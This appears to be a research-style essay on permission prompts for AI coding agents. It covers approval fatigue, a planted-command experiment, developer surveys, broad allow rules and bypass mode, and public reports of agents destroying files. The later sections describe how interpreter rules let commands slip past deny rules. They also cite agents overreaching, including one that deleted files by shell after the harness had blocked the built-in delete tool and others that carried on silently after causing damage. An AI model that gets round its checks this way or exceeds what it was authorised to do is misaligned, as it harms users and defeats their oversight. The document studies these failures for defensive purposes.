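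Some of the annoyance was deliberate. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, said in CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users". Microsoft wanted people to stop running their computers with full administrator rights, and software makers to stop writing programs that needed them.

Software makers did respond. Fathi's *User Account Control*, a Microsoft post from October 2008, reports that the share of sessions with a prompt fell from half in Vista's first months to 33% (a session ran from login to logout, or at most a day). The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Fathi attributed part of the drop in prompts to computers getting older, since people install less software after the first few months.

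The prompts worked less well on users. People with administrator accounts on home computers approved 89% of them in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that users were answering out of habit. A high approval rate can also mean that most requests are legitimate.

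Most users nevertheless left UAC on. After a magazine editor claimed that most people turned it off almost immediately, Microsoft checked 9 million sessions from October to December 2007, excluding computers on its own network. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. Cross later gave 88% as the share of users, which is a different measure because frequent computer users contribute more sessions. Fathi said some expert users had disabled UAC and admitted that the setting was hard to find, so more people may have wanted to disable it.

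A UAC prompt usually follows something the user has just done, such as opening an installer, so the user is already at the screen and can answer quickly. Some people removed the prompts anyway, which suggests that annoyance can be reason enough even when waits are short. Long waits may also be a cause in coding agents, where a task can run for hours and stop for a prompt at any point.

For Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the prompts and gave users more choice. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a post from January 2009, describes four settings, from notifying users of every system change to never notifying them. The new default no longer asked for approval when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft later said Windows 7 would show 29% fewer prompts than Vista, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

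Before settling on that default, Microsoft gave half of a group of test users the quieter setting and the other half the full set of prompts. DeVaan wrote that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. Users saw more than two in about 1 session in 24 with the quieter setting and 1 in 6.7 with the full one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often malware infected the two groups' computers. DeVaan did not give the size of the groups or the number of infections, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

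## How carefully people read permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve permission prompts even more readily than Vista's users approved UAC prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they accepted 93% of prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company took such a high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

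Refusals fell by more than half, from 7 in every 100 prompts to 3. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have read less carefully by August, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, because anyone who disliked the prompts could switch to auto mode from March onwards. Both rates are calculated per prompt rather than per person, so someone who answers 200 prompts a day counts ten times as much as someone who answers 20.

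### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it would approve 100%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, even though the second reviewer misses every dangerous command.

More generally, if a share h of requests should be refused and the user catches a share d of those and refuses nothing else, the approval rate is 1 − h · d. The table includes a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the requests that should be refused, the rate in the experiment described below.

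| Requests that deserve refusal | Approval rate if the user catches all of them | If the user catches 13.6% | If the user catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.6% | 100% |

If users caught every request that deserved refusal and refused nothing else, Anthropic's 97% approval rate would mean that 3% of requests deserved refusal. If they caught only 13.6% of such requests, it would mean that about 22% did, and few people would keep using an agent that bad. So if users really are that inattentive, most of their refusals must have some other cause. People also refuse harmless commands, for instance because they want the agent to try another approach. The 3% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous commands users stop.

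Users reject plans far more often than individual actions. Anthropic reports that they turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they don't approve whatever appears on the screen. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more closely than individual actions, because a plan bundles many steps and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of steps independently, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for changes, and it wastes little work because the agent has not started.

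Developers seem to pay more attention to an agent's direction than to its commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The reason may just be that developers encounter misunderstandings more often.

### An experiment with a planted command

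A more direct test is to show people a request they should refuse and see whether they refuse it. For the study it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour the study was measuring.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded that 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's model approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

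Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Model approver blocked it | Model approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between the testers and the approver.

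The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that the approver stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the approver's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. The commands that were hard for the model to judge seem to have been hard for people too. However, these testers had been answering prompts all along, and someone who gets only a few prompts a day from the approver might read them more closely.

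Every planted command deserved refusal, so the experiment did not measure how often the testers would refuse harmless ones. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% despite being useless. Anthropic separately measured how often the approver blocks harmless actions, but it gives no such figure for the testers.

### Longer sessions and falling attention

Anthropic had already written in a May 2026 article that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. In the experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The approver's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, at least for a model.

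In the cost model from the previous section, each prompt guarded against an average loss of $2, so a prompt is worth $0.34 to someone who catches 17% of harmful actions and $0.10 to someone who catches 5%. If delay costs $0.50 a minute, an average wait of twelve seconds would cancel out the $0.10.

Still, the fall may reflect differences between testers rather than a decline in anyone's attention. Each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who reads every prompt takes longer and gets through fewer of them, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been mostly people who clicked quickly from the start.

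The catch rate could drop from 17% to 5% even if nobody's reading habits changed. In an extreme case, 17% of testers would read every prompt and the rest would read none, but readers would make up only 5% of those who reached the later prompts. A cleaner test would include only people who answer well over 50 prompts and randomly assign each to see the dangerous one early or late. Anthropic does not say that it did this.

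It also does not give the number of testers in the late group. The overall catch rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most of the planted commands probably came earlier. If the late group had 200 people, for example, a 5% catch rate would be based on ten refusals.

Even if the whole decline is real, approval fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failure. They were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. If they had stayed as alert as they were then, the overall catch rate would have been only three or four percentage points higher.

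### How far the experiment applies to real work

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It included the underlying counts, from which readers can work out the full table. But the announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because they were not working in their own code. Most people in the survey by Salerno and colleagues granted requests more readily in controlled environments, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The catch rate on a company's live systems could therefore be higher than 13.6%.

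Other features of the experiment should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, and the command was clearly dangerous and had nothing to do with the task. Real overreach is often less obvious. In its March article, Anthropic called it tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving but goes beyond what the user authorised. A request to delete a dozen remote branches fits that description, because the developer did ask for old branches to be deleted.

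The testers' background is also uncertain. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as paid developers in its chart caption, as Willison reproduces it. Professional software testers may know less about shell commands than developers do.

Each person saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether one tester in seven always reads carefully or everyone reads carefully one time in seven. If the difference is between people, the average is a poor guide to how well a developer who checks each command would do. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In an earlier test, auto mode's approver had missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach.

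People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions refused about 60% of the overreaching actions that came up in individual prompts (they approved 40.3%). They had few actions to review, and judging them was their main task. The 13.6% is better read as the result of one demanding setting than as a fixed limit on human attention.

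Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but pointed out that the approver would still have let 11% of the commands through. Even if testers had caught three times as many, they would still have caught far fewer of these commands than the approver. The 13.6% figure is much less certain outside the test.

### Developers who review code carefully

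Surveys can cover people working on their own projects, but the answers are self-reported. Wu and colleagues asked developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of agent action "without close review". Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type.

That figure counts anyone with at least one such habit. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% (reading secrets and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet, outside services or connected tools). Wu and colleagues point out that skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk.

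Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. A difference that small could easily be chance, although the sample is also too small to rule out a real one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of often approving actions this way runs from 59% lower among careful code reviewers to 42% higher.

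Wu and colleagues suggest that the two habits may be separate because developers review code after it is written and can return to it, whereas to approve an action they must predict its effect, often in the middle of something else. That effect may never appear in the code, so a reviewer could read every line the agent wrote without learning that it had deleted a colleague's branch.

Some reviewing habits were linked to more careful approval. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, less often approved four types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Perhaps a diff gives them something concrete to check before they answer. But only 6 of 76 pairings of a reviewing habit with an action type showed a significant link, and one of those was in the opposite direction, as developers who consulted documentation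 were more likely to let the agent read secrets without a close look.

Wu and colleagues found that the link between greater autonomy and less scrutiny was strongest for sensitive work. Greater autonomy in planning, architecture and security was linked to less scrutiny of all seven types of action, while greater autonomy in documentation and research was not linked to less scrutiny of any. They conclude that developers may give requests the least attention where they delegate the most.

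This makes approval a weak safeguard for many of the people who depend on it. In the survey, 63% of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, making this the most common protection. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so the others would have had less information about what the agent had done if they had approved something harmful by mistake.

### Knowing the risks

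Developers who knew about past trouble were not more careful either. In the survey, 73% of developers were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with a password written into it. Of those, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 developers who reported no such awareness.

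Developers who knew of an incident had 2.76 times the odds of frequently approving prompts without close review, after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited. The adjustment barely reduced the association, but this does not show that reading about incidents makes developers careless. People who use agents heavily hear more stories and also answer more prompts. The researchers did not measure workload or the number of prompts each person faced, and either could affect both whether developers know of an incident and how often they approve without close review.

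Cause and effect could also run in reverse, because a developer who approves commands without reading them is more likely to have an incident of their own and would then count as aware. A single survey cannot show whether awareness came before the habit. Some people may also tick more boxes in any survey, which would create a link between unrelated questions. Autonomy and light scrutiny could also go together because someone who trusts the agent may both give it more freedom and read its requests less closely.

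The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported scrutinizing requests less than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. This may be because they have more requests to answer or better protection elsewhere. The result is still worrying, because a careless approval in such systems can do the most harm.

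One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had the opposite reaction, and said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Both results can be true, because stories may make some people more careful even if most people who have heard them are not careful.

Wu and colleagues excluded 251 submissions because people completed the survey too quickly. Many may have come from bots or from people who only wanted the $6 payment. But if some came from real developers who rush through forms, those developers may rush through permission prompts too, and leaving them out would make the sample look more careful than developers in general.

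### Reading, skimming and approving by default

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly how people handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. The shares total slightly more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer, and some may read one request carefully and skim the next.

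Many developers look at only part of a request. In the survey, 31.8% said they checked the file it named and 25.2% focused on the command or title. This saves time, but they can miss the danger. In the branch example, a developer who sees `git push` at the start of the command and the right project name beside it could approve the deletion without reading the part that specifies it.

Interview participants gave different reasons why careful reading is hard to keep up. One described checking each request and approving it by hand as "exhausting". Another said there was no way to go through them all. A third participant often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Slowing the agent down so that it asked less often would help only some of these people.

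Salerno and colleagues think the one in three who said they had become less careful over time may be an undercount, because people were reporting on themselves. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully, perhaps because people can care about what an agent is allowed to do and still skim its prompts.

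Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer. The researchers had no records of what respondents actually clicked.

### What people say and what they do

These self-reports are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86.4% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If 47.7% of the testers had read the command carefully and everyone else had missed the danger, only about 29% of the careful readers would have caught it. There is a similar gap between the experiment and Wu and colleagues' survey, in which no more than 36% of respondents said they often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review.

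The surveys and the experiment covered different people in different settings, so the gap between their results does not measure how much developers exaggerate. The testers may have taken less care because nothing of theirs was at risk. Survey respondents described their usual habits, and someone who reads most requests can still miss an important one.

People can also read a command without understanding it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. A developer may read all of a long shell command, recognise most of it, and assume the rest is harmless.

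Many respondents said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky or unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle many prompts, but it only works if people can tell at a glance which ones are risky. The planted command was dangerous and presumably unexpected, so if the testers were using this strategy, they usually failed to spot the risk.

People do not always overstate their attention to permission prompts. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that listed an app's permissions before installation on an Android phone. They surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Egelman's slides on the study (2012) report that 17.5% of survey respondents said they looked at permissions, and 17% of the laboratory group actually did so during installation. The close match is partly luck, since 17% of 25 people is only about four.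 But phone users may also have felt less pressure than professional developers to say that they read security messages.

### Habituation to warnings

People usually respond less to something as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. In the brain, it appears as repetition suppression, in which nerve cells respond less to something they have already encountered. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* links this to "warning fatigue", in which people who repeatedly see the same security messages take fewer precautions.

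Habituation to warnings can begin very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings, using functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones.

A drop in attention within one laboratory session might disappear by the next day, so *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week, and found that the pattern held. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment, in which people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings.

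These studies may explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even near the start. If the brain's response starts to fall at the second exposure, a tester who has answered ten prompts is already well past the steepest part of the decline. People who use coding agents every day might start a session in that state. Anthropic does not report how much experience its testers had with such agents, so this is a guess.

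Permission prompts also differ from the warnings in these experiments because the command changes each time, while the frame and buttons stay the same. The new text might hold some of users' attention, or they might get used to the frame and stop reading the command. Brain imaging of repeated warnings cannot show which happens to a developer in the middle of a task.

Some inattention has little to do with repetition. Egelman reports that 42% of participants in Felt and colleagues' laboratory study were unaware that Android permissions existed, so they could not have grown tired of reading them. A new user of a coding agent may likewise see the prompt as a step in getting the work done rather than a decision about safety.

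Habituation and ordinary tiredness would both make people miss more as a session goes on, but a change in the prompt's appearance should affect them differently. When Vance and colleagues showed some users warnings that kept changing in appearance, those users' compliance fell much more slowly and remained high after three weeks. If habituation causes the decline in attention during coding sessions, developers should immediately pay somewhat more attention to a prompt that suddenly looks different, whereas tired developers would probably miss the contents of that prompt too.

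## Switching the prompts off, and what follows

Users who have stopped reading permission prompts can keep approving them one at a time or change their settings so that fewer appear. Claude Code offers that choice in the prompt itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a shell command can offer four options: run it, run it and stop asking about similar commands, run it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second and third options also reduce the number of later prompts.

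### From one approval to bypass mode

Suppose the agent wants to run `npm test`, which runs the tests in a JavaScript project. If the developer picks the second answer, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file allowing `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The rule applies to every later session in that project, but permission to edit files ends with the current session. If she gives the same answer to a chain of commands, Claude Code can save up to five rules at once.

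A narrow rule like this fits the earlier cost model because it removes only prompts that rarely matter. A rule becomes a problem when it covers much more than the request that led to it. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that appeared after a user asked to replace one word in one file. The agent had written a script of several commands, and the prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The rule as worded would cover many edits besides the one the user requested.

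Users can also write rules themselves. `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every Git command, including the one that deletes branches on the server. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, but this check doesn't apply to rules that users type into the settings. It also warns about some loose patterns at startup.

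The last step is blanket auto-approval, which Claude Code offers as bypass mode. According to Anthropic, users can start Claude Code in this mode with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag or through their personal settings, but a settings file inside a project cannot turn it on. Rules that forbid an action still apply, but allow rules become redundant. If a session started with the mode enabled, the dialog for approving a plan offers to switch to it for the rest of the session. Accepting that offer approves nearly every action the agent takes afterwards, including actions the plan didn't mention.

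The studies of coding agents do not show whether users take these steps in order. Some may turn on bypass mode on their first day, and others may never go beyond a rule for running tests.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost any command

The `python` command runs code written in the Python programming language. An allow rule for every command that starts with `python` therefore lets the agent run any Python code, including code that deletes files, contacts servers or starts other programs. In the branch example, the agent could run a short Python script that deletes the branches. The harness would allow it under the `python` rule, even if the developer had never allowed `git push`. The agent might do this without trying to get around her settings, since a script is an ordinary way to delete a dozen branches.

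In Manual mode, she would normally see a prompt when the agent saved the script, because edits need approval. She would not see that prompt if she had already allowed edits, if the agent put the code in the command itself (which Python permits), or if the script was already in the project. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine in a prompt but runs whatever the file contains.

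Rules for other programs can be just as broad. Node runs JavaScript just as `python` runs Python. Some tools start other commands inside a prepared environment, and Anthropic warns that a rule for one of these tools covers whatever command follows, including one that deletes the whole folder. A rule that forbids `git push` would not stop a Python script from running it, because the harness compares the rule with the command's text, which mentions only Python. Anthropic says in its documentation that such rules are not a security boundary and refers users to sandboxing.

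Still, these broad rules are understandable. A Python developer may use the same command to run tests, start a server and process data, with different text after it each time. A narrow rule would miss most of these uses, so the prompts would continue.

Anthropic's Claude Code treats the broad rules as permission to run anything, so it suspends them in auto mode to keep commands from skipping the model approver. It restores them as soon as the user changes mode. A developer who goes back to Manual mode for more control may therefore find that her Python commands now run with no check, because her old rule applies again.

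### How many users have loosened approval

Anthropic published several figures on these settings in its August 2026 announcement making auto mode the default. The figures cover June 2026 and have different denominators. "Bash" is a common shell, and Claude Code's shell tool has the same name.

| Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | Had manually created a Bash allow rule |
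| 5% | Probably the same users | Had a rule that allows any shell command |
| Another 43% | Probably the same users | Had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node |
| 62% | "Users", with no further definition | Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on Bash |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Started in bypass mode |

The 5% and the 43% appear to be parts of the 49.5%. Together they make 48%, which would leave about 1.5% of active command-line users with only narrower rules. On that reading, almost everyone who wrote a Bash rule wrote one that allows practically anything. Anthropic's sentence could also mean 5% and 43% of the people who had written a rule, though that fits the wording less well. In that case, about 24% of active command-line users had such a broad rule. On either reading, a large minority had prompts that a Python or Node script could avoid.

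Anthropic adds that "that share", probably the 49.5%, was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. At that rate it would pass 75% in about six months. Part of the growth may come from rules staying in place until someone removes them, which lets the share keep rising even if people write new rules no faster than before. Since August, auto mode has also changed what the broad rules do, so a later figure would be hard to compare with June's.

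The 62% includes both users who once stopped prompts for a single command, such as `npm test`, and users who run every session in bypass mode. Clicking "don't ask again" also creates an allow rule, so many of the 62% may also be among the 49.5%, and adding the two figures would count those users twice.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so the share of people who use bypass mode could be much smaller. If one user in ten always started in that mode and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, that tenth would account for a quarter of all sessions. The figure also doesn't show how many of these sessions ran in containers, where Anthropic recommends using the mode. If most did, 25% would be much less worrying.

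### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who stops approving actions in advance can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found signs of this among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved about 20% of them, and users with about 750 sessions fully auto-approved over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

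Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. It argued that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

However, the two trends may come from different people. Some experienced users might auto-approve everything and never interrupt, while others keep their prompts and interrupt more often. Both averages would then rise even though nobody had switched from approving actions to interrupting them. Checking this would require the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone. Anthropic's article breaks interruptions down by experience and by task complexity, but not by approval setting.

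Some of the rise in interruptions may also come from a change in how users object. In Manual mode, a user can stop an unwanted command by refusing the prompt, but with prompts off, the user has to interrupt. If the study did not count refusals as interruptions, interruptions would rise even if users objected as often as before. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

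Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they are mostly steering the work. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. None of the five listed reasons is stopping a dangerous command, but the list is not exhaustive, and some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

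Researchers outside Anthropic found fewer interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their agent logs with their code. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user prompts. The figures on interruptions and questions come only from the Claude Code sessions, so that they can be compared with Anthropic's.

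| Event | Frequency in SWE-chat |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for clarification | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |
| The user interrupts | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| The user corrects or rejects the work, or reports a failure, after the turn | About 46% of prompts |
| The user interrupts or pushes back afterwards | 50.2% of prompts |

The ranges cover sessions in which the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the committed code. Users interrupted the agent at similar rates in all three groups, so those who left the coding to it did not compensate by stopping it much more often.

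Anthropic found that Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, at least on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, people interrupted more often than the agent asked, and Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how rarely it asked. The two studies may have counted questions differently. SWE-chat's example of a clarifying stop uses Claude Code's question dialog, and counting only dialogs would miss questions the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of a reply.

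Many of the interruptions in SWE-chat also came when the agent had already stopped. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a plan, although presenting plans made up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. These users redirected the agent before it changed any code, in effect refusing the changes in advance. They depended on the harness to stop the agent first.

Users in SWE-chat supervised the agent by far most often after it had finished. This often works for code, because users can discard what they don't want, and only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. But people mainly correct what they notice. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything, yet a scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed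 in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to weak supervision.

SWE-chat's users are also unusual, because they work on public projects and adopted a new logging tool early. About 16% of sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. Sessions that users abandoned without committing anything may be missing. A language model labelled the corrections and rejections, with some errors.

### What an interruption cannot undo

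A developer can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but interrupting is much less useful against a command that finishes in a second. If the agent deletes the remote branches without asking, she can read the command only as it runs. She can stop the next one, and perhaps restore the branches from a colleague's copy.

Some effects cannot be undone. As Zhong and colleagues note, nobody can make a leaked password secret again. The agent may also give the user no reason to step in. In 68% of publicly reported cases of file damage where the report showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

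Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its public API, which other companies use to access its models, appeared irreversible. But an agent takes many actions. If that rate applied independently to each of 100 actions, the chance of at least one being irreversible would be 55%. Most irreversible actions would do no harm, since they include things like sending a customer an expected email. The rate may also be lower for coding agents working on local files.

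Interruption also requires someone to be watching, and a developer who turned prompts off so that the agent could work through lunch will not be there when it reaches the branches. Interruption can replace approval when the developer stays at the desk and mistakes are slow or reversible. The published averages do not show how many people who auto-approve are in that position.

### Trust, waiting, annoyance or different users

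Anthropic's main explanation for the rise in auto-approval was growing trust. A simpler possibility is that individual users didn't change, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more inclined to auto-approve from the start.

The study appeared on 18 February 2026, about five months after the earliest sign-ups it covered. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged nearly five a day. Suppose 20% of new users use the tool this heavily and auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, while the other 80% auto-approve 15% and soon stop using it. The average share of sessions auto-approved would rise from 20% among new users to 40% among those who remained, even if no one became more trusting.

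Heavy users might also see more prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value and the user's occupation. If every action were equally likely to need approval, an expert using Manual mode would get more than twice as many prompts per instruction as a novice. That could annoy experts into using auto-approval, even if they trusted the agent no more than novices did. However, the study defines expertise as knowledge of the task, which a heavy user of Claude Code may not have.

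Prompts also burden some developers far more than others. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of GitHub Copilot records from June 2026 and found a median of 13 tool calls per session, while the busiest tenth of sessions had more than 111. Most tool calls need no approval, but someone who regularly runs the busiest sessions has far more chances to be annoyed by prompts than the typical user. According to Anthropic, one of its customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A customer story in a product announcement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what developers have told interviewers.

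Long waits may also lead people to use auto-approval. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch for that long, and if a prompt appears halfway through while they are away, the agent does nothing until they return. But long turns could just as easily be a result of auto-approval as a reason for it, because an agent that never stops for permission can run for longer.

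To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people from their first session, including those who later quit. The researcher would also need to record each session's permission mode, every prompt, how long the user took to answer it, and what happened just before a user changed the mode. The pattern before a switch should differ depending on whether trust, waiting or annoyance caused it. If the difference came from who keeps using the tool, individual users' settings would hardly change.

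| Study | What it offers | What its published results lack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Auto-approval by number of sessions | Individual users' histories, and the prompts and waits before a switch |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Agent actions by user expertise | Approval settings |
| Liu and colleagues | Linked sessions from 3.2 million users | Approval settings among the listed fields, and more than one week of data |
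| Baumann and colleagues | Transcripts with interruptions and corrections | Results by permission mode |
| Zhu and colleagues | The permission mode of each session, and tool timings | Timings by mode, and more than 43 developers |

None of these studies separates the explanations. Anthropic could probably do so, since it says it can link a user's Claude Code sessions and examine whole workflows. Until it or another company publishes such an analysis, the rise from 20% to over 40% shows that auto-approval is more common among heavy users, but not why.

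### Damage in public reports

Zhong and colleagues compiled the best collection of problems, 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage.

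The researchers traced 168 reports at least partly to the model and 218 to the harness, with many in both groups. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide well. These two counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

Manual approval would not have prevented everything on the list. The researchers did not count user review among the causes in 185 reports, and a person read some of the 31 uninformative prompts. A developer who turns off auto-approval will still see commands whose effects she cannot judge.

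Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to put right, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring files from backups. The 40% included total losses (23%) and partial ones (17%), such as the loss of recent work that the user had not yet committed to Git. Zhong and colleagues don't give separate recovery figures for auto-approved sessions, so it is unclear whether those ended worse.

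These reports cannot show how often accidents happen, because they include neither the total number of accidents nor the number of sessions in which one could have occurred. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a lost file they restored in a minute, and they cannot post about damage they never discovered. More than two-thirds of the reports (205) are GitHub issues, so a product whose users complain there will appear more often. The counts for Claude Code (97) and Cursor (37) therefore do not show which is safer.

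The reports cannot show how much riskier auto-approval is. It contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. If 10% of sessions had used it, and users were equally likely to report all problems, those sessions would have produced reports at about 3.4 times the rate of other sessions. At a 25% share, the ratio would fall to 1.1, and at 40%, auto-approval would look safer than manual approval. Anthropic's figure of 25%, from June 2026, cannot establish the actual share because it covers only one product and dates from after the reports were collected. Sessions in bypass mode may also be longer than others, or more likely to run in a container where little can go wrong.

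Anthropic has better data but has not published this comparison either. Its August announcement compares serious harm in flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode, but gives no figure for bypass mode.

### Two cases where the setting is known

Individual accounts can show how changing a setting leads to damage, if they record the setting. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user disabled the agent's delete protection so that it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

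The user had a sensible reason and loosened only one protection, well short of blanket auto-approval. But the setting applied to every deletion, so it exposed many files besides the duplicates. A saved allow rule carries the same risk if it outlasts the task the user wrote it for. Delete protection might not have saved the project anyway, since the collection includes cases in which agents deleted files with shell commands after the harness had blocked the built-in tool.

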